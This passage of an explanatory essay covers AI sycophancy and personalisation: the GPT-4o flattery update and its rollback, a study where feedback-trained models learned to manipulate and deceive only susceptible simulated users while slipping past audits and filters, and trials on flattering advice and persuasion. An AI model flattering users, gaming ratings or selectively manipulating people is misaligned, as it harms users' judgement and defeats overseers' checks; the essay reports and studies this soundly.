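- The automatic tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy.

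The trial with users was especially unlikely to catch the fault, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and training had already rewarded the model for earning good ones. Testing the model with the same ratings is like using a reward model to grade answers it helped to select. OpenAI weighed the favourable numbers against the testers' doubts and released the update.

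By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when other measurements look good.

The episode is strong evidence that a model can pass a company's tests and still behave badly with real users, but weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a comparison that removed one change at a time. It said that information stored in memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general effect.

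This was also a failure of pooled training, since the rewards from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings trained one model for everybody. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and offered more personalisation as part of the solution. It argued that one default personality couldn't suit 500 million weekly users. Letting users choose a blunter assistant helps those who want one, but the users most drawn to flattery could choose more of it, or a system that learned from their ratings could flatter them more without their choosing it.

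### Learning whom to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested a more extreme version of this risk before the GPT-4o update. The researchers trained language models on ratings from simulated users in settings such as therapy, booking travel and political questions. The models learned to manipulate and deceive users when this earned better ratings. In one experiment, only 2% of the users were susceptible. The model learned to recognise them from what they wrote and manipulate them, while treating the others properly.

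This follows from how the reward works. If manipulation pleases 2% of users and annoys the rest, manipulating everyone lowers the average rating. A model that can tell the two groups apart can manipulate only the 2% and get the higher rating from each group. Aligning a model to individual users depends on the same ability to treat users differently, and a memory profile would make susceptible users easier to recognise.

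Such a model is also hard to detect. An auditor who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user, and average satisfaction would look fine. Williams and colleagues tried adding safety training and using other language models to filter out bad answers. These measures helped in some settings, but in others the manipulation became subtler.

The users were simulated, and the researchers had made some of them easy to manipulate, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen with real people. Still, ordinary training on feedback was enough to produce the behaviour without anyone intending it. Carroll's work on influenceable preferences explains why a system might gain by changing its users.

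### How flattering advice affects people

Sycophancy would matter less if people discounted it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng and colleagues tested whether they do. They first found that 11 models approved of users' actions "49% more often" than human advisers did.

The 49% figure is probably a difference in percentage points. Part of the comparison used Reddit posts whose writers other members had judged to be in the wrong, as in the 38-user study. By that standard, the human approval rate for those posts is zero, and a relative increase from zero is undefined. If human advisers approved 40% of the time, a relative increase of 49% would take the rate to about 60%, while an increase of 49 percentage points would take it to 89%.

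The researchers then ran three experiments with about 2,400 people. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic model or a more candid one. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were more convinced afterward that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

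The researchers assigned participants to models at random, so the difference in attitudes must come from the models and not from the kind of person who seeks out flattery. The researchers could not have learned this from ChatGPT's records. The ratings also help explain the GPT-4o update, because participants preferred the model that gave them worse advice, and a thumbs-up button would have recorded that preference.

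The experiments measured only what people intended to do just after a conversation, and some may have apologised later anyway. The researchers also made the models sycophantic on purpose instead of letting them adapt to each person. So the evidence that personalisation harms relationships combines two separate findings, that memory profiles made some models more agreeable and that agreeable models made people less willing to make up. A trial that switched a real product's memory on for some users and off for others could test both steps together.

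### Does personal information make a model more persuasive?

Two large persuasion trials seem to disagree about whether a model is more persuasive when it knows about the person it is talking to. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people in the United States hold short online debates with either another person or GPT-4. Some of the opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With these facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64.4% of the debates where the two differed in persuasiveness. Without them, it was about as persuasive as a human.

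In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom. Personalising the arguments shifted people's opinions by less than one additional point on a 100-point scale. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

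Much of the disagreement comes from what each trial compared. The 64.4% figure comes from comparing GPT-4 that had personal information with human opponents who didn't, so it combines the effect of using GPT-4 with the effect of the information. Hackenburg and colleagues isolated the effect of the information by comparing models with and without personalisation. The trials also report different quantities. Winning 64.4% of debates corresponds to 81% higher odds of being the more persuasive side, not to opinions moving 81% further. The smaller trial is also much less precise, with a 95% interval of 26% to 161% for the increase in odds.

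The form of the conversation may matter too. Salvi and colleagues used a fixed sequence of opening, rebuttal and conclusion, so GPT-4 had to write its first argument before the participant had replied. In a freer conversation, people reveal their concerns as they talk. A model can respond to those concerns directly, so a profile listing age and party membership adds little.

The larger trial is the better guide to how much basic personal information adds to persuasion, and it suggests the effect is small. Neither trial gave a model the kind of profile a product builds up over months. Knowing that someone is 45 and votes conservative is much less useful for changing their mind than knowing that they are lonely, worried about money and inclined to trust whatever the assistant tells them.
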